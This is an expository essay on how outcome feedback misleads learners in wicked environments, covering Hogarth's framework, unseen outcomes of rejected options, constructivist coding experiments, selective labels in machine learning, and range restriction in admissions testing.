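# How feedback misleads learners in wicked environments

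## What a learner needs from feedback

A wicked learning environment is one in which the experience people learn from differs systematically from the situations where they will apply it. In a kind learning environment, the two match. This distinction comes from the psychology of judgment and helps to explain why doctors, employers, lenders and admissions officers can judge thousands of cases, see the outcomes of many of them, and grow more confident without becoming more accurate. The learner can also be an organisation that revises its hiring rules based on results, or a statistical model trained on past decisions. All these learners depend on outcome feedback, which is information about what happened after someone acted on a judgment.

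The standard example of misleading feedback is a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for spotting typhoid fever in its early stages. Lewis Thomas told the story in *The Youngest Science* (1983), and *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) begins with it. The physician believed that the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before predicting typhoid. His predictions always came true because his hands were spreading the infection. "He was a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary," Thomas wrote. Typhoid Mary was Mary Mallon, an Irish cook who carried the bacterium without symptoms and spread it in the New York households where she worked (*The Strange Case of Typhoid Mary*, Nautilus, 2016).

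This anecdote does not show how common such cases are. It is instructive because the physician did little wrong by ordinary standards. He made definite predictions and found out what happened to his patients, and his record was perfect. Seeing another hundred patients would only have improved that record, while infecting more people. To discover his mistake, he needed to know how often patients developed typhoid when he had not touched their tongues, and his routine gave him no reason to check.

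### Missing, noisy and misleading feedback

Small changes to the story show the difference between three conditions that are easy to confuse. Suppose the physician had washed his hands, but his patients all went home before any symptoms appeared and nobody told him how they fared. He would have had no feedback, so experience would not have changed his belief about tongues, whether it was right or wrong.

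Suppose instead that he washed his hands and heard about every patient, but the hospital laboratory mixed up one result in ten at random. This noisy feedback would make some of his correct diagnoses look wrong and some of his errors look correct, so his record would understate whatever skill he had. But if the tongue did carry a sign of typhoid, patients with the sign would still test positive more often than those without it, and he would notice the difference after seeing enough patients.

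The feedback he received was plentiful and true, since the patients really did have typhoid, but it misled him. He took the reports as evidence that he could detect typhoid from patients' tongues, when they were evidence that his hands were spreading it.

Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, makes the same distinction between missing and misleading feedback. People cannot learn from feedback they never receive, and some of the feedback they do receive only strengthens a false belief. In one of his examples, a lender may wait a long time to learn whether a loan was sound, and the decision to lend or refuse can itself affect how the borrower fares. Weather forecasters do much better, which Hogarth attributes largely to accurate feedback. Their feedback is good because they see the next day's weather whatever they predicted, and the forecast does not affect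 it.

The idea grew out of a 1978 paper in which Einhorn and Hogarth examined how people come to trust their own judgment, and keep trusting it, when its validity is low or even zero (described in Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981, *Behavioral Decision Theory*). They argued that decision makers seldom see what became of the options they turned down, and that the successes they do see may owe little to good judgment. Hogarth built on that analysis in *Educating Intuition* (2001), where he introduced the term "wicked" with the typhoid physician as his example. At first, the term covered feedback that was poor, misleading or absent. The 2015 paper recast the idea as a comparison between two settings, so it also covers cases where the feedback is entirely accurate and the learner still goes wrong.

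### Two settings and six ways they can match

Hogarth and colleagues argue that everyday judgment involves two populations, so it fits badly with textbook statistics, which usually assumes one. In the textbook case, an investigator draws a random sample from a population, calculates something, and applies the result to the rest. In everyday judgment, a person finds out how things go together in a learning setting, L, and uses that knowledge to predict or choose in a target setting, T. The key factor is how the information in L compares with the information in T.

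The paper's running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to select job candidates. L contains the test scores and later job performance that the manager has seen for past applicants. T contains the new candidates. The manager must also have in mind, perhaps without noticing, the group to which the lesson is supposed to apply, which statisticians call the reference class. The paper sorts the possible relations between L and T into six cases and gives each a letter.

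Cases A and B are both kind environments. In case A the two settings match exactly. In the example, test scores and performance have a correlation of 1.0, so the manager can predict a candidate's performance exactly from the score. Case B is the realistic version, in which scores and performance are only loosely related. A plot of one against the other looks like an ellipse instead of a line, but the scatter is due only to chance.

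The other four cases are wicked. In case C, L is only a part of T. The manager hires nobody who scores below 10, so he or she has performance data only for people who scored 10 or more, but new candidates come from the whole range. Survivorship bias is another example, in which people study the firms or funds that lasted and forget the ones that disappeared. The problem can also arise without the learner causing it, as when somebody has to predict beyond the range of any past data.

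Case D reverses the relation, so T is only a part of L. The local university lowers its admission standards, and highly qualified graduates stop appearing among the applicants. The manager does not know this. The manager's memories are all accurate, but some describe people who no longer apply. How much this misleads the manager depends on what is being predicted. If a given score still means what it used to, predictions for individual candidates can remain sound, but the manager will expect too many excellent applicants in the next round.

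In case E the settings overlap but differ systematically. Candidates who score above 10 get the job and then get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which raises their performance. The manager sees good results from high scorers and credits the test. The physician made the same mistake when he took the effects of his own actions as proof of his insight. Case E also covers a manager who faces C and D at once, with no data on low scorers and an applicant pool that has changed without the manager noticing.

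Finally, in case F, L and T have nothing in common. The manager judges candidates by physical appearance, which has no relation to how well they work. This case fits less well with the others, because a manager who recorded every new employee's appearance and performance could discover that the two were unrelated. The failure therefore seems to lie at least partly in not checking.

### A thousand applicants

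To see what a learner is missing, it helps to put numbers on the missing part. Take an employer with 1,000 applicants and 200 places. Of the 1,000, 600 would succeed in the job if they got it and 400 would fail. These are invented figures, and in real life nobody would know the 600. Suppose to begin with that the employer's judgment is worthless, no better than drawing names from a hat. On average the applicants then fall into four cells like this:

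| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Rejected | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all applicants, accepted or not, who would succeed, which here is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The selection ratio is the share the employer accepts, which is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The success rate among the accepted is 120 out of 200, also 60%.

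A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if the employer had made the other decision. For each of the 800 rejected applicants, it is how they would have done in the job. The whole lower row of the table consists of such outcomes, so the employer cannot fill it in by watching what happens. Rejected applicants may thrive somewhere else, but that is an outcome in a different job.

Validity is how strongly the employer's judgments are related to the outcomes they are meant to predict, across all cases. Here it is zero, because accepted and rejected applicants would succeed at the same rate, 60%. If the employer had some skill, 150 of the 200 accepted applicants might succeed, leaving 450 potential successes and 350 potential failures among the rejected. The accepted applicants would then succeed 75% of the time, while the rejected would have succeeded about 56% of the time. The gap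 between these rates indicates validity, and calculating it requires both rows.

Psychologists usually express validity as a correlation, which is 0 when judgments and outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they correspond perfectly. The correlation is about 0.15 for the employer with some skill. Even an employer whose 200 choices all succeeded would reach only about 0.41, because there would be no places for 400 other applicants who would also have succeeded. So a low correlation in a table like this one does not always mean poor judgment. Hogarth also points out that a correlation rests on assumptions about how to measure outcomes and count errors, which do not always suit yes-or-no judgments.

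The employer can work out the selection ratio and the success rate among the accepted, but not the base rate or the validity, because both depend on the lower row.

### Why a larger sample cures only noise

Suppose the employer with some skill uses past hires to judge how good applicants are in general. More hires reduce the chance error in that estimate, but not the bias from leaving out the people who were rejected. If the true success rate among people hired this way is *p*, and the employer has seen *n* of them, the typical chance error in the observed rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Using the same figures, with *p* at 75%, the error is about 3 percentage points after 200 hires and about 0.3 points after a hundred such rounds, or 20,000 hires.

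After a hundred rounds of hiring, the estimate is ten times more precise than after the first, but it has settled on 75%, while the base rate is 60%. The 15-point gap has been there since the first round because it comes from which applicants the employer gets to see, and hiring more people in the same way doesn't change that. If anything, the employer is worse off, because the extra data seems to justify more confidence in the wrong estimate. If the employer had filled the places at random, the observed rate would have approached 60%.

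Hogarth gives the example of children, who do not naturally arrive at the idea that the world is round, because the ground they walk on seems flat. Walking farther does not correct the mistake, since the ground still seems flat.

Hogarth and colleagues write that real mismatches often mix random and systematic causes, and that larger samples "might not help". They also warn that "kind" does not mean "easy". A larger sample gives a learner in case B a better estimate of how test scores relate to performance, but it does not reduce the scatter around that relation. If the scatter is wide enough, predictions in case B can be worse than those in case C. This concession is hard to reconcile with the paper's stronger claim that a kind environment is a *necessary* condition for accurate inference. A manager who has only seen high scorers may still predict low scorers' performance tolerably well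 if the pattern happens to continue below the cut-off. It is safer to say that the manager cannot know from experience whether it does.

Hogarth and colleagues think that people mostly assume L matches T, and they give reasons why this is understandable. Often a judgment only has to get the direction roughly right. Assuming a match is also simple, whereas correcting for a mismatch requires people to reflect on the quality of their own information. Even when people know that cases are missing, it is unclear, even in principle, how to correct for observations they do not have. Drawing on the work of the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, Einhorn and Hogarth add that people outside the laboratory may not realise there is anything to learn, and may find it hard to tell whether they have learned it.

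### What the framework leaves out

Hogarth and colleagues present the six cases only as a classification. Environments can be more or less kind or wicked, and the letters do not measure the degree. The paper also does not deal explicitly with environments that change over time. Hogarth and colleagues suggest that these are usually wicked, probably examples of case E, but can be kind when the learner can pick up the pattern of change from experience, as with the seasons.

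The framework's larger omission is how learners think. It treats people as naive statisticians whose judgments mainly reflect the information in front of them. Experiments that Hogarth and Soyer published in 2011 give this view some support. In a deliberately kind environment, people watched the results of a chance process one after another, then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. But the framework does not explain why irrelevant information sways people, or how they weigh and combine information, for instance when they add quantities they should multiply. An error in a kind environment must therefore come from the person, while an error in a wicked one may come from the environment, the person, or both, and may look the same in each case. For example, people who see a correlation that does not exist may have met a filtered set of cases, or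 they may have expected the correlation before they saw any cases.

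## When the outcomes of rejected options are never seen

Employers, lenders and admissions officers usually learn how the people they accepted turned out, but not how the people they rejected would have done. They can calculate the success rate among those they accepted, but that rate can mislead them about their skill because it also depends on how many applicants would have succeeded if accepted and on how selective they were.

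### What moves the success rate

In the example with 1,000 applicants and 200 places, an employer who chose at random saw 60% of the new hires succeed, while an employer with some skill saw 75%. Skill explains the 15-point difference, but only because both employers had the same applicants and number of places.

The table below keeps that modest skill fixed and varies everything else. In the table's model, the employer scores all the applicants and accepts the highest scorers. Scores follow one bell curve among applicants who would succeed and another among those who would fail, and the average is about half a standard deviation higher in the first group. With a base rate of 60% and 200 places, 150 of the accepted applicants succeed, as in the original example.

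| Base rate | Selection ratio | Success rate with no skill | Success rate with modest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 90% | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| 60% | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 5% | 60% | 81% |

An employer with no skill at judging applicants, hiring for a job that 90% of them could do, has a higher success rate than a modestly skilled employer hiring for a job that 60% could do. If the two compared their success rates, they would wrongly conclude that the first was the better judge of people.

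Being more selective also improves the record, provided the employer has some skill. If a modestly skilled employer has to cut hiring from 500 places to 50, the success rate rises from 69% to 81%. The employer might well think their judgment has improved, but they are using the same judgment to pick from further up the list. The number of good applicants turned away rises from 255 to 560, and the employer never sees how any of them would have performed.

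### Counting every rejection as correct

Suppose each employer also assumes that everyone they rejected would have failed. The employer who drew names from a hat made 440 correct decisions out of 1,000, by accepting 120 people who succeeded and rejecting 320 who would have failed. Counting all 800 rejections as correct raises that total to 920. The modestly skilled employer made 500 correct decisions but counts 950.

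The effect on apparent validity is even larger. If none of the 800 rejected applicants would have succeeded, the random employer's decisions would correlate with outcomes at about 0.74, an extraordinary result for any hiring method. The real correlation is zero. For the modestly skilled employer, the correlation would be about 0.84 under the same assumption, but it is really about 0.15.

This way of counting also makes employers seem more accurate when they reject more people. With 500 places, the modestly skilled employer makes about 590 correct decisions but counts 845. Cutting the places to 50 lowers the number of correct decisions to about 430 but raises the count to 990. That 990 out of 1,000 mostly reflects how few places there were, not the employer's insight.

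### How confidence can grow without validity

Einhorn and Hogarth opened their 1978 paper with La Rochefoucauld's remark that everyone complains about their memory and no one complains about their judgment. They wanted to explain why people stay confident in their judgment even in clinical settings, where studies had found that experts predicted poorly.

In their model, a person forms an overall judgment of each case, acts on it, and then uses the results to decide how good the judgment was. But the action determines which results the person sees. An employer who believes they can spot talent would learn most from applicants who looked unpromising and then did well. The random employer rejected 480 people who would have done well, and so never found out about them. The 80 hires who failed show that some decisions were wrong, but not that the rejected applicants were just as good as those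 hired.

People also tend not to look for evidence against their beliefs. In their 1981 review, Einhorn and Hogarth asked how many readers test their political or religious views by buying newspapers and books that oppose them. They reported that attempts to make people seek such evidence had mostly failed.

In the model, good outcomes depend on the validity of the judgment, the base rate, the selection ratio and any treatment effect, meaning a change in the outcome caused by what happens to people after they are accepted. The person making the judgment sees only the combined result. Each good outcome acts as reinforcement, much as a reward does in a learning experiment. The person's confidence depends on how much experience they have and on how frequent and important the good and bad outcomes are.

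The random employer has 120 successes and 80 failures after one round, and about 1,200 successes and 800 failures after ten, so the lead of successes over failures grows from 40 to about 400. If successes and failures carry equal weight and confidence rises and falls with this difference, the employer becomes steadily more confident while validity stays at zero. The same arithmetic can discourage someone who deserves more confidence. With a base rate of 30%, the modestly skilled employer gets about 90 successes and 110 failures per round, and could lose faith in a method that works better than chance.

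People seem to remember counts better than rates. In experiments with simulated opinion polls, the psychologist William Estes found that people stored the results as frequencies. Turning a frequency into a probability requires attention to the times when the event did not happen, and Einhorn and Hogarth thought this extra work might explain why people stick with counts. A manager who can name thirty excellent hires may never have asked how many people they hired in all, let alone how the rejected applicants would have done.

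Einhorn and Hogarth found that their formal model produced and sustained overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. This shows that confidence can grow this way, but not how often it does. They did not expect higher stakes to solve the problem. They cited experiments in which larger payoffs did not reliably reduce extreme overconfidence, and pointed out that clinicians, who presumably care about being right, still did worse than statistical formulas. People might seek help with an important decision, but only if they know they need it.

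### Outcome-irrelevant learning structures

Einhorn coined the term "outcome-irrelevant learning structures" for tasks in which good results do nothing to correct bad judgment. When a person does not know, or badly misunderstands, how such a task produces its outcomes, positive feedback can be irrelevant to the quality of the judgment, or even harmful. The idea resembles what the psychologist B. F. Skinner called superstition, in which an animal repeats whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived.

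One example in the 1981 review is a consumer who buys only products that pass every one of several tests. Suppose the consumer chooses a kettle with a familiar brand, a good review and a price under some limit, and it works. If nearly all kettles work, this is no evidence that the tests help, because a kettle that failed all three would probably have worked too. But the satisfied consumer keeps using the tests for other products, including ones where they may be useless.

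It is unclear whether the good outcome has reinforced the rule, buying that brand of kettle, or both. This seems to depend on how aware people are of their own rules, and someone who has never put a rule into words will find it hard to notice that it needs testing. Einhorn (1982), in *Learning from experience and suboptimal rules in decision making*, treated this as part of the larger problem of how people test and keep rules of thumb in the face of experience, and when they fail to learn about the mistakes those rules cause.

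Decision theorists' standard advice is to judge a decision by how the person made it and ignore how it turned out. Einhorn and Hogarth saw merit in this but thought people could not do it. Outcomes are visible and often unambiguous, whereas evaluating a decision process is complicated and requires a correct understanding of the task, which these learners lack. Even understanding the task does not guarantee learning.

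### People who treat their rejections as correct

All of this assumes that people respond to missing outcomes in a particular way. Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Constructivist Coding* and found that learning from selective feedback did not impair performance. They concluded that people had reconstructed their experience using general knowledge of how the task worked, rather than simply recording the outcomes they had seen.

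In *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), 64 people read descriptions of companies and picked the ones they expected to make a profit. Each description had four features, such as the number of staff, with values from 0 to 10. The features counted towards the outcome with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and half of the companies were profitable. Half of the participants had 120 trials and learned the outcome every time. The other half learned the outcome only for companies they picked, which is known as conditional feedback. They had 240 trials, so someone who picked half of the companies would see as many outcomes as a participant in the full-feedback group. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without any feedback.

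In this final test, people trained with full feedback picked 52% of the companies, close to the true base rate of 50%. People trained with conditional feedback picked only 33%. Elwin and colleagues attributed the gap to what they called constructivist coding, in which people who see no outcome record the outcome they believe would have occurred. Someone who passes over a company because it looks unprofitable remembers it as unprofitable. A model that coded every rejection this way predicted that the conditional-feedback group would pick 34%.

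People could reject so many more companies without performing worse because being stricter need not reduce accuracy much. Suppose profitable companies look better than unprofitable ones by one standard deviation on average. Someone who picks the best-looking half will classify about 69% of companies correctly, and someone who picks the best-looking third will classify about 67% correctly. The stricter person misses more profitable companies but avoids more unprofitable ones, and the two effects nearly cancel. The stricter person's visible record is even better, since about 76% of the companies they pick are profitable, compared with 69% for the other person.

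This kind of accuracy treats both mistakes as equally serious. The stricter person finds only half of the profitable companies, while the other finds 69% of them. That difference is large for rejected applicants and for an investor who can absorb a few losses but needs to find the winners, yet an overall accuracy score mostly hides it.

Ghaffarzadegan built a simulation to show how a habit of treating rejections as correct would make someone stricter over time. The simulated learner accepts any case that looks better than a threshold. After each mistake, the threshold moves part of the way towards the case that caused it:

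change in threshold = (how good the case looked − threshold) / *t*

where a larger *t* means slower adjustment. With full feedback, accepting a bad case raises the threshold and rejecting a good case lowers it. In a run with a base rate of 50%, these two forces brought the threshold to its best value, even though it had started far too low. With conditional feedback and every rejection coded as correct, the learner never notices rejecting a good case. Only bad acceptances can move the threshold, and they always move it up, so the learner accepts fewer and fewer cases. The pressure eases only because a stricter learner accepts fewer bad cases. Assuming that every rejection was a mistake also produced a large bias.

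The simulation could reproduce the 33% result with many different combinations of skill, adjustment speed and confidence in rejections, so the fit does not show how any participant was thinking. In all of those combinations, the learner believed their rejections were right more often than they were.

If this explanation is correct, the bias should depend on the base rate of good cases, because assuming that rejected cases were bad is nearly right when most cases are bad. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) compared base rates of 20%, 50% and 80% in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* and found roughly this pattern. At 50% and 80%, people with conditional feedback accepted fewer cases than people with full feedback. At 20%, they eventually accepted about the same share, though they took longer to get there. Full feedback led to the best performance overall, but the difference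 was small after 300 learning trials. Stewart and colleagues considered these results partial support for constructivist coding. Their simulations also suggested that people were overconfident when they received no feedback.

Some people received partial feedback. The name suggests that they saw the outcomes of some trials regardless of what they had decided. If so, their results help to separate the effects of scarce feedback from those of selective feedback. At base rates of 50% and 80%, partial feedback was nearly as good as full feedback, while conditional feedback left people too reluctant to accept. Partial feedback did worst at a base rate of 20%, where people were apparently still learning after 500 trials.

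### People who take the record at face value

Other experiments have produced the opposite mistake. *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté* (Esponda and Vespa, 2015) gives the example of a Hollywood studio that hires readers to recommend screenplays. The readers know how past films did, but not how the unmade ones would have done. If the studio tends to make the better films and the readers forget this, they will think new projects are safer than they are and recommend too many.

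Esponda and Vespa studied this in an experiment with 134 people. In each of 100 rounds, a participant recommended either a risky project or a safe one. The risky project paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. The safe project's payoff varied from round to round between 1.25 and 4.75, and the participant knew it before choosing. Two computer programs also made recommendations, and the majority decided. Participants found out whether the risky project was good only when the majority had chosen it. Nobody told them that the chance of a good project was 25%, or how often the programs made mistakes.

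For 68 of the participants, the programs recommended projects at random. These people saw good outcomes in 24.9% of the risky projects that went ahead. At the end, their average estimate of the chance of a good project was 30.6%, not far from what they had seen.

For the other 66 participants, the programs always recommended the risky project when it was good and a third of the time when it was bad. Good projects were therefore more likely to go ahead, and 56.1% of the risky projects that participants saw were good. On average, participants estimated the chance that a risky project was good at 48.4%, nearly twice the true figure.

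Participants could have reached the correct answer, 25%, simply by counting the missing outcomes as failures, as people in the company experiment seem to have done. Both programs recommended every good project, so every good project went ahead whatever the participant said, and any risky project that did not go ahead must have been bad.

They could have done better still by looking only at the rounds in which their own vote decided the outcome. In those rounds the programs disagreed, so the project was always bad, and the best policy was never to recommend it. Participants with the informed programs estimated, on average, that the risky project was good in 44.6% of the rounds in which their vote was decisive, but the correct figure was zero.

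Their choices were a little better than their beliefs. By the end, the typical participant with informed programs preferred the risky project whenever the safe one paid less than about 2.50. Someone who took the record at face value and was indifferent to risk would have set this limit at 3, and someone who understood the selection would have set it at 1. Participants were more likely to change their limit after a round that their own vote had decided, and Esponda and Vespa estimate that the median participant gave such rounds about three times as much weight as others. The extra weight did not help much because only a third of rounds were decided this way. Essentially nobody fully corrected for the selection, even after 100 rounds of a task designed to make this correction easy.

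### When filling in helps and when it entrenches error

So people who lack the same kind of information may become either too strict or too optimistic. A plausible reason for the difference is that participants in the company experiment had studied each company they rejected and formed an opinion of it, which they could use in place of the missing outcome. Participants in the project experiment knew nothing about the individual projects before they voted, and other decision makers did much of the filtering. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

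Whether ignoring the missing cases or counting them all as failures does less harm depends on how often the rejected would have succeeded. Let *s* be the share of cases accepted, *p* the success rate among the accepted, and *q* the rate at which the rejected would have succeeded. The true base rate is *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*. Ignoring the missing cases gives an estimate of *p*, which is too high by (1 − *s*)(*p* − *q*) when the accepted are better than the rejected. Counting them all as failures gives *sp*, which is too low by (1 − *s*)*q*. The second error is smaller when *q* is less than half of *p*.

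For the modestly skilled employer, *p* is 75% and *q* is about 56%, so counting rejected applicants as failures makes the estimated base rate much less accurate. The true rate is 60%, but ignoring the rejected applicants gives 75%, and assuming they would all have failed gives 15%. The same assumption improves the estimate for a very good judge of a difficult job. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants could do the job, and the judge accepts 200 people, including 160 of those who could do it. The true base rate is 20%. Ignoring the rejected applicants gives 80%, while counting them as failures gives 16%.

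Filling in missing outcomes by assuming that every rejection was correct therefore works best for people who are already good at telling cases apart, or who face mostly bad cases. People can't learn from their own rejections whether either is true of them. Regardless of its effect on the estimated base rate, the assumption also makes their judgments seem more valid than they are whenever any rejected case would have succeeded.

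General knowledge can help people make less crude guesses about rejected applicants than "they would all have failed", and an accurate guess is better than none. But if that knowledge is wrong, the guesses can seem to confirm it. For example, an employer who wrongly believes that people without a degree cannot do a certain job will reject them all and remember each one as unsuitable. After a few years, the employer seems to have hundreds of cases supporting the belief, but all of them are assumptions based on it. An employer who wrongly thinks that such people are excellent will hire some of them and discover the mistake.

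Mistaken ideas about a task can persist even when people get feedback. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020), in *Mental Models and Learning*, studied base-rate neglect, which is judging how likely something is from the evidence at hand while ignoring how common it is. They compared a task in which most people started with this error to one that ruled it out but offered similar opportunities to learn. In the first task, people learned slowly and only partially over 200 rounds of feedback. An employer who never hires anyone without a degree gets no feedback on how those applicants would have performed.

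### Selective labels in machine learning

A statistical model trained on past decisions has the same gap in its training data. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and labels are selective when they exist only for cases that were decided one way. A bank has repayment labels only for people who received loans, and a court has records of reoffending before trial only for defendants whom a judge released. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and three colleagues formalised the problem in two papers in 2017.

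*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) states the mismatch as a difference between two probabilities. Let *X* be the information about a case, *Y* the outcome and *D* the human decision, with *D* = 1 when the decision allows the outcome to be seen. The developer wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of the outcome given the information. A model trained on the labelled cases instead estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of the outcome given the same information and that a person accepted the case.

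A common remedy is reweighting. If the employer accepted one in four applicants of some type, each of those hires counts four times, so that they stand in for the three who were rejected. The modestly skilled employer's 1,000 applicants might break down like this:

| Applicants | Number | Accepted | Succeeded | Estimated successes in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 400 | 150 | 120 | 320 |
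| Experience but no degree | 400 | 50 | 30 | 240 |
| Neither | 200 | 0 | unknown | no estimate |

Each hire with a degree counts as about 2.7 applicants (400/150), and each hire with experience but no degree counts as eight. The reweighted estimate is that 560 of the 800 applicants in these two groups would succeed. This improves on the raw record because it corrects for the employer's preference for graduates.

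None of the 200 applicants with neither a degree nor experience was hired, so their weight would be 200/0, which is undefined, and no hire can stand in for them. Anywhere from none to all of them might have succeeded, so the overall base rate could be between 56% and 76%. More hiring under the same rule would not narrow that range. A model can still produce a prediction for these applicants, but only by extending patterns from other people, and the result can't be checked against the data.

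Statisticians call the missing requirement positivity, meaning that every type of case must have some chance of receiving a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that it often fails under selective labels because people always reject the cases they find easiest to reject. Sometimes the law requires the rejection. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model of how released defendants behave will have little or no data on them.

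Reweighting also assumes that accepted and rejected cases of the same recorded type are alike. If the employer hired the graduates who interviewed well, and nobody recorded how the interviews went, the 150 hired graduates may be better than the 250 who were rejected. Counting each hired graduate 2.7 times would then repeat the error on a larger scale.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some of the missing labels. They train a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because every case has a decision. If the model gives a case almost no chance of acceptance, they treat the outcome the experts implicitly predicted as the true outcome. Then they reweight the remaining cases. This is a restricted form of constructivist coding, since it treats a rejection as correct only when experts would consistently reject such a case.

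They tried the method on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with over 800 pieces of information about each. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days, and it was available only for reports the workers had passed on for investigation.

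With the real data, the extra labels made little difference to overall performance. Workers had been almost certain to screen out only a few of the reports they rejected, so the method could add few labels, and a model trained only on the investigated reports already gave those cases fairly low risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues then altered the data so that many more reports were screened out, all of them correctly. A model trained only on the visible outcomes now did badly on the cases that workers confidently screened out. Testing it on other investigated reports did not reveal the problem, because those reports included no such cases.

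The altered data show that filling in missing outcomes can help a model when the experts are right, as the researchers had ensured they were. Experts can also agree because they share a misconception, a possibility that De-Arteaga and colleagues left for later work. If every employer in an industry turns away applicants with neither a degree nor experience, this method would treat their agreement as expertise and train the model on 200 failures that nobody had observed. Someone would have to hire a few of those applicants to find out whether they would have failed.

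## How selection distorts the cases that are seen

An employer's records leave out rejected applicants, but the data on accepted applicants can also be misleading. Choosing people for certain qualities changes how those qualities relate to each other, and to success, within the chosen group. A university that studies only its own students may find almost no relationship between their entrance test scores and their later performance, even if the test was a good way to choose them. The success rate among accepted applicants often makes the people who chose them look better at choosing than they are, but the weaker relationship between scores and success within the group usually makes a useful test look worse than it is.

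Selection can also happen gradually, when early results determine how many more cases a learner sees. People then tend to underrate whatever disappointed them at first.

### Range restriction

Suppose test scores correlate at 0.5 with later success across all applicants, and a university admits people on their scores alone. The admitted students all have fairly high scores, but their health, motivation and luck vary as much as anyone's. Differences in score therefore explain only a little of the variation in their success, and the correlation among them is lower than 0.5. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

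Let *r* be the correlation among all applicants, and let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among the admitted divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. The correlation among the admitted is then

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.5, this gives 0.25/√0.8125, or about 0.28. If scores follow a bell curve, admitting roughly the top quarter of applicants produces a *u* of about 0.5.

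The formula assumes that an extra point on the test predicts the same improvement everywhere on the scale, and that people scatter equally widely around the prediction at every score. Among all applicants in the example, the test accounts for 25% of the variance in success and everything else for 75%. Halving the spread of scores quarters the test's contribution, from 25 to 6.25, and leaves the other 75 unchanged. The test then accounts for 6.25 parts in 81.25, or about 8% of the variance, and the correlation is the square root of that, 0.28.

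The figure of 0.28 correctly describes the admitted students. The university would be wrong to use it to decide whether to keep the test, because the test is meant to sort applicants. If the university knows *u*, it can reverse the formula to recover 0.5.

### Admitting people on the sum of two strengths

Few universities admit people on a single score. More often, strong reference letters can make up for a low score, and vice versa. Among those admitted, people with low scores tend to have excellent letters, because they would not have got in otherwise.

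The effect is large. Weissman (2020), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, considers two qualities that are unrelated among applicants, follow bell curves and count equally toward admission. If a university admits everyone whose total is above average, the two qualities correlate at −1/(π − 1), or about −0.47, among the admitted. This happens because selection narrows the spread of the total but not the spread of the difference between the two qualities. The admitted students are similar in overall strength but still vary widely in which quality they are stronger in.

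The table uses invented figures to show how this affects a test. In both columns, test scores and letters are unrelated among applicants, and letters correlate at 0.5 with success. The test in one column predicts success equally well, and the test in the other doesn't predict it at all.

| Who is admitted | Correlation of a good test with success | Correlation of a worthless test with success |
|---|---|---|
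| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Top half on the test alone | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Top half on test plus letters | 0.27 | −0.20 |
| Top tenth on test plus letters | 0.14 | −0.29 |

Among admitted students, higher scores on a worthless test appear to go with worse performance, because the students who got in on their scores had weaker letters. The good test's correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.27 when the university admits the top half on the combined total, although the standard deviation of scores falls only to 83% of its original value. Correcting the 0.27 with the range-restriction formula, using that 83%, would raise it only to about 0.32.

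Comparing students whose letters were equally good would remove the problem in this example. That requires the university to have recorded what its committee thought of each letter and anything else that influenced the decision.

*A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) illustrates the effect with professional basketball. Height helps a player, but among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season it was not significantly correlated with points scored or with a broader measure of contribution to wins. The players ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches, so a lack of variation in height doesn't explain the result. A short player has to be exceptional at nearly everything else to reach the NBA, while a very tall one may get there mostly because of height.

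They then simulated ten million applicants to a degree programme. Each applicant had four hidden characteristics that determined the chance of finishing. The programme had a test score, grades, letters and a personal statement for each applicant, and admitted the 10% with the highest sum of these four measures. In one version, the test was valid and overlapped somewhat with grades, as grades did with letters. The correlation between test scores and completion vanished among admitted applicants, even though their scores covered nearly 80% of the range. The test was still useful, since dropping it from admissions lowered the completion rate from 62.8% to 60.8%.

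When Huber and colleagues replaced the test scores with random numbers, the correlation among admitted students turned negative, and it stayed negative even when the programme rejected only 5% of applicants. They concluded that a correlation of zero in this group is evidence in favour of a test, since a worthless test should show a negative correlation.

This inference holds only if committees actually let high scores make up for other weaknesses, which the simulations cannot show. A worthless test that committees ignored would also show no correlation. Programmes also differ in funding and support, and Huber and colleagues acknowledge that pooling them could hide a negative correlation. The effect of light selection may also be too small to detect. In the model behind the table, rejecting 5% of applicants gives a worthless test a correlation of only −0.05, and a study would need around 3,000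 students to have a good chance of detecting it.

### The dispute over the GRE

These effects are central to an argument about the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which American graduate programmes long required. Critics often point to eminent scientists who scored badly. Small (2017) used simulations to show that such people should exist if success depends on several qualities, even when the test is a good predictor. Small also found that the correlations researchers observe depend as much on how programmes selected their students as on what causes success among applicants.

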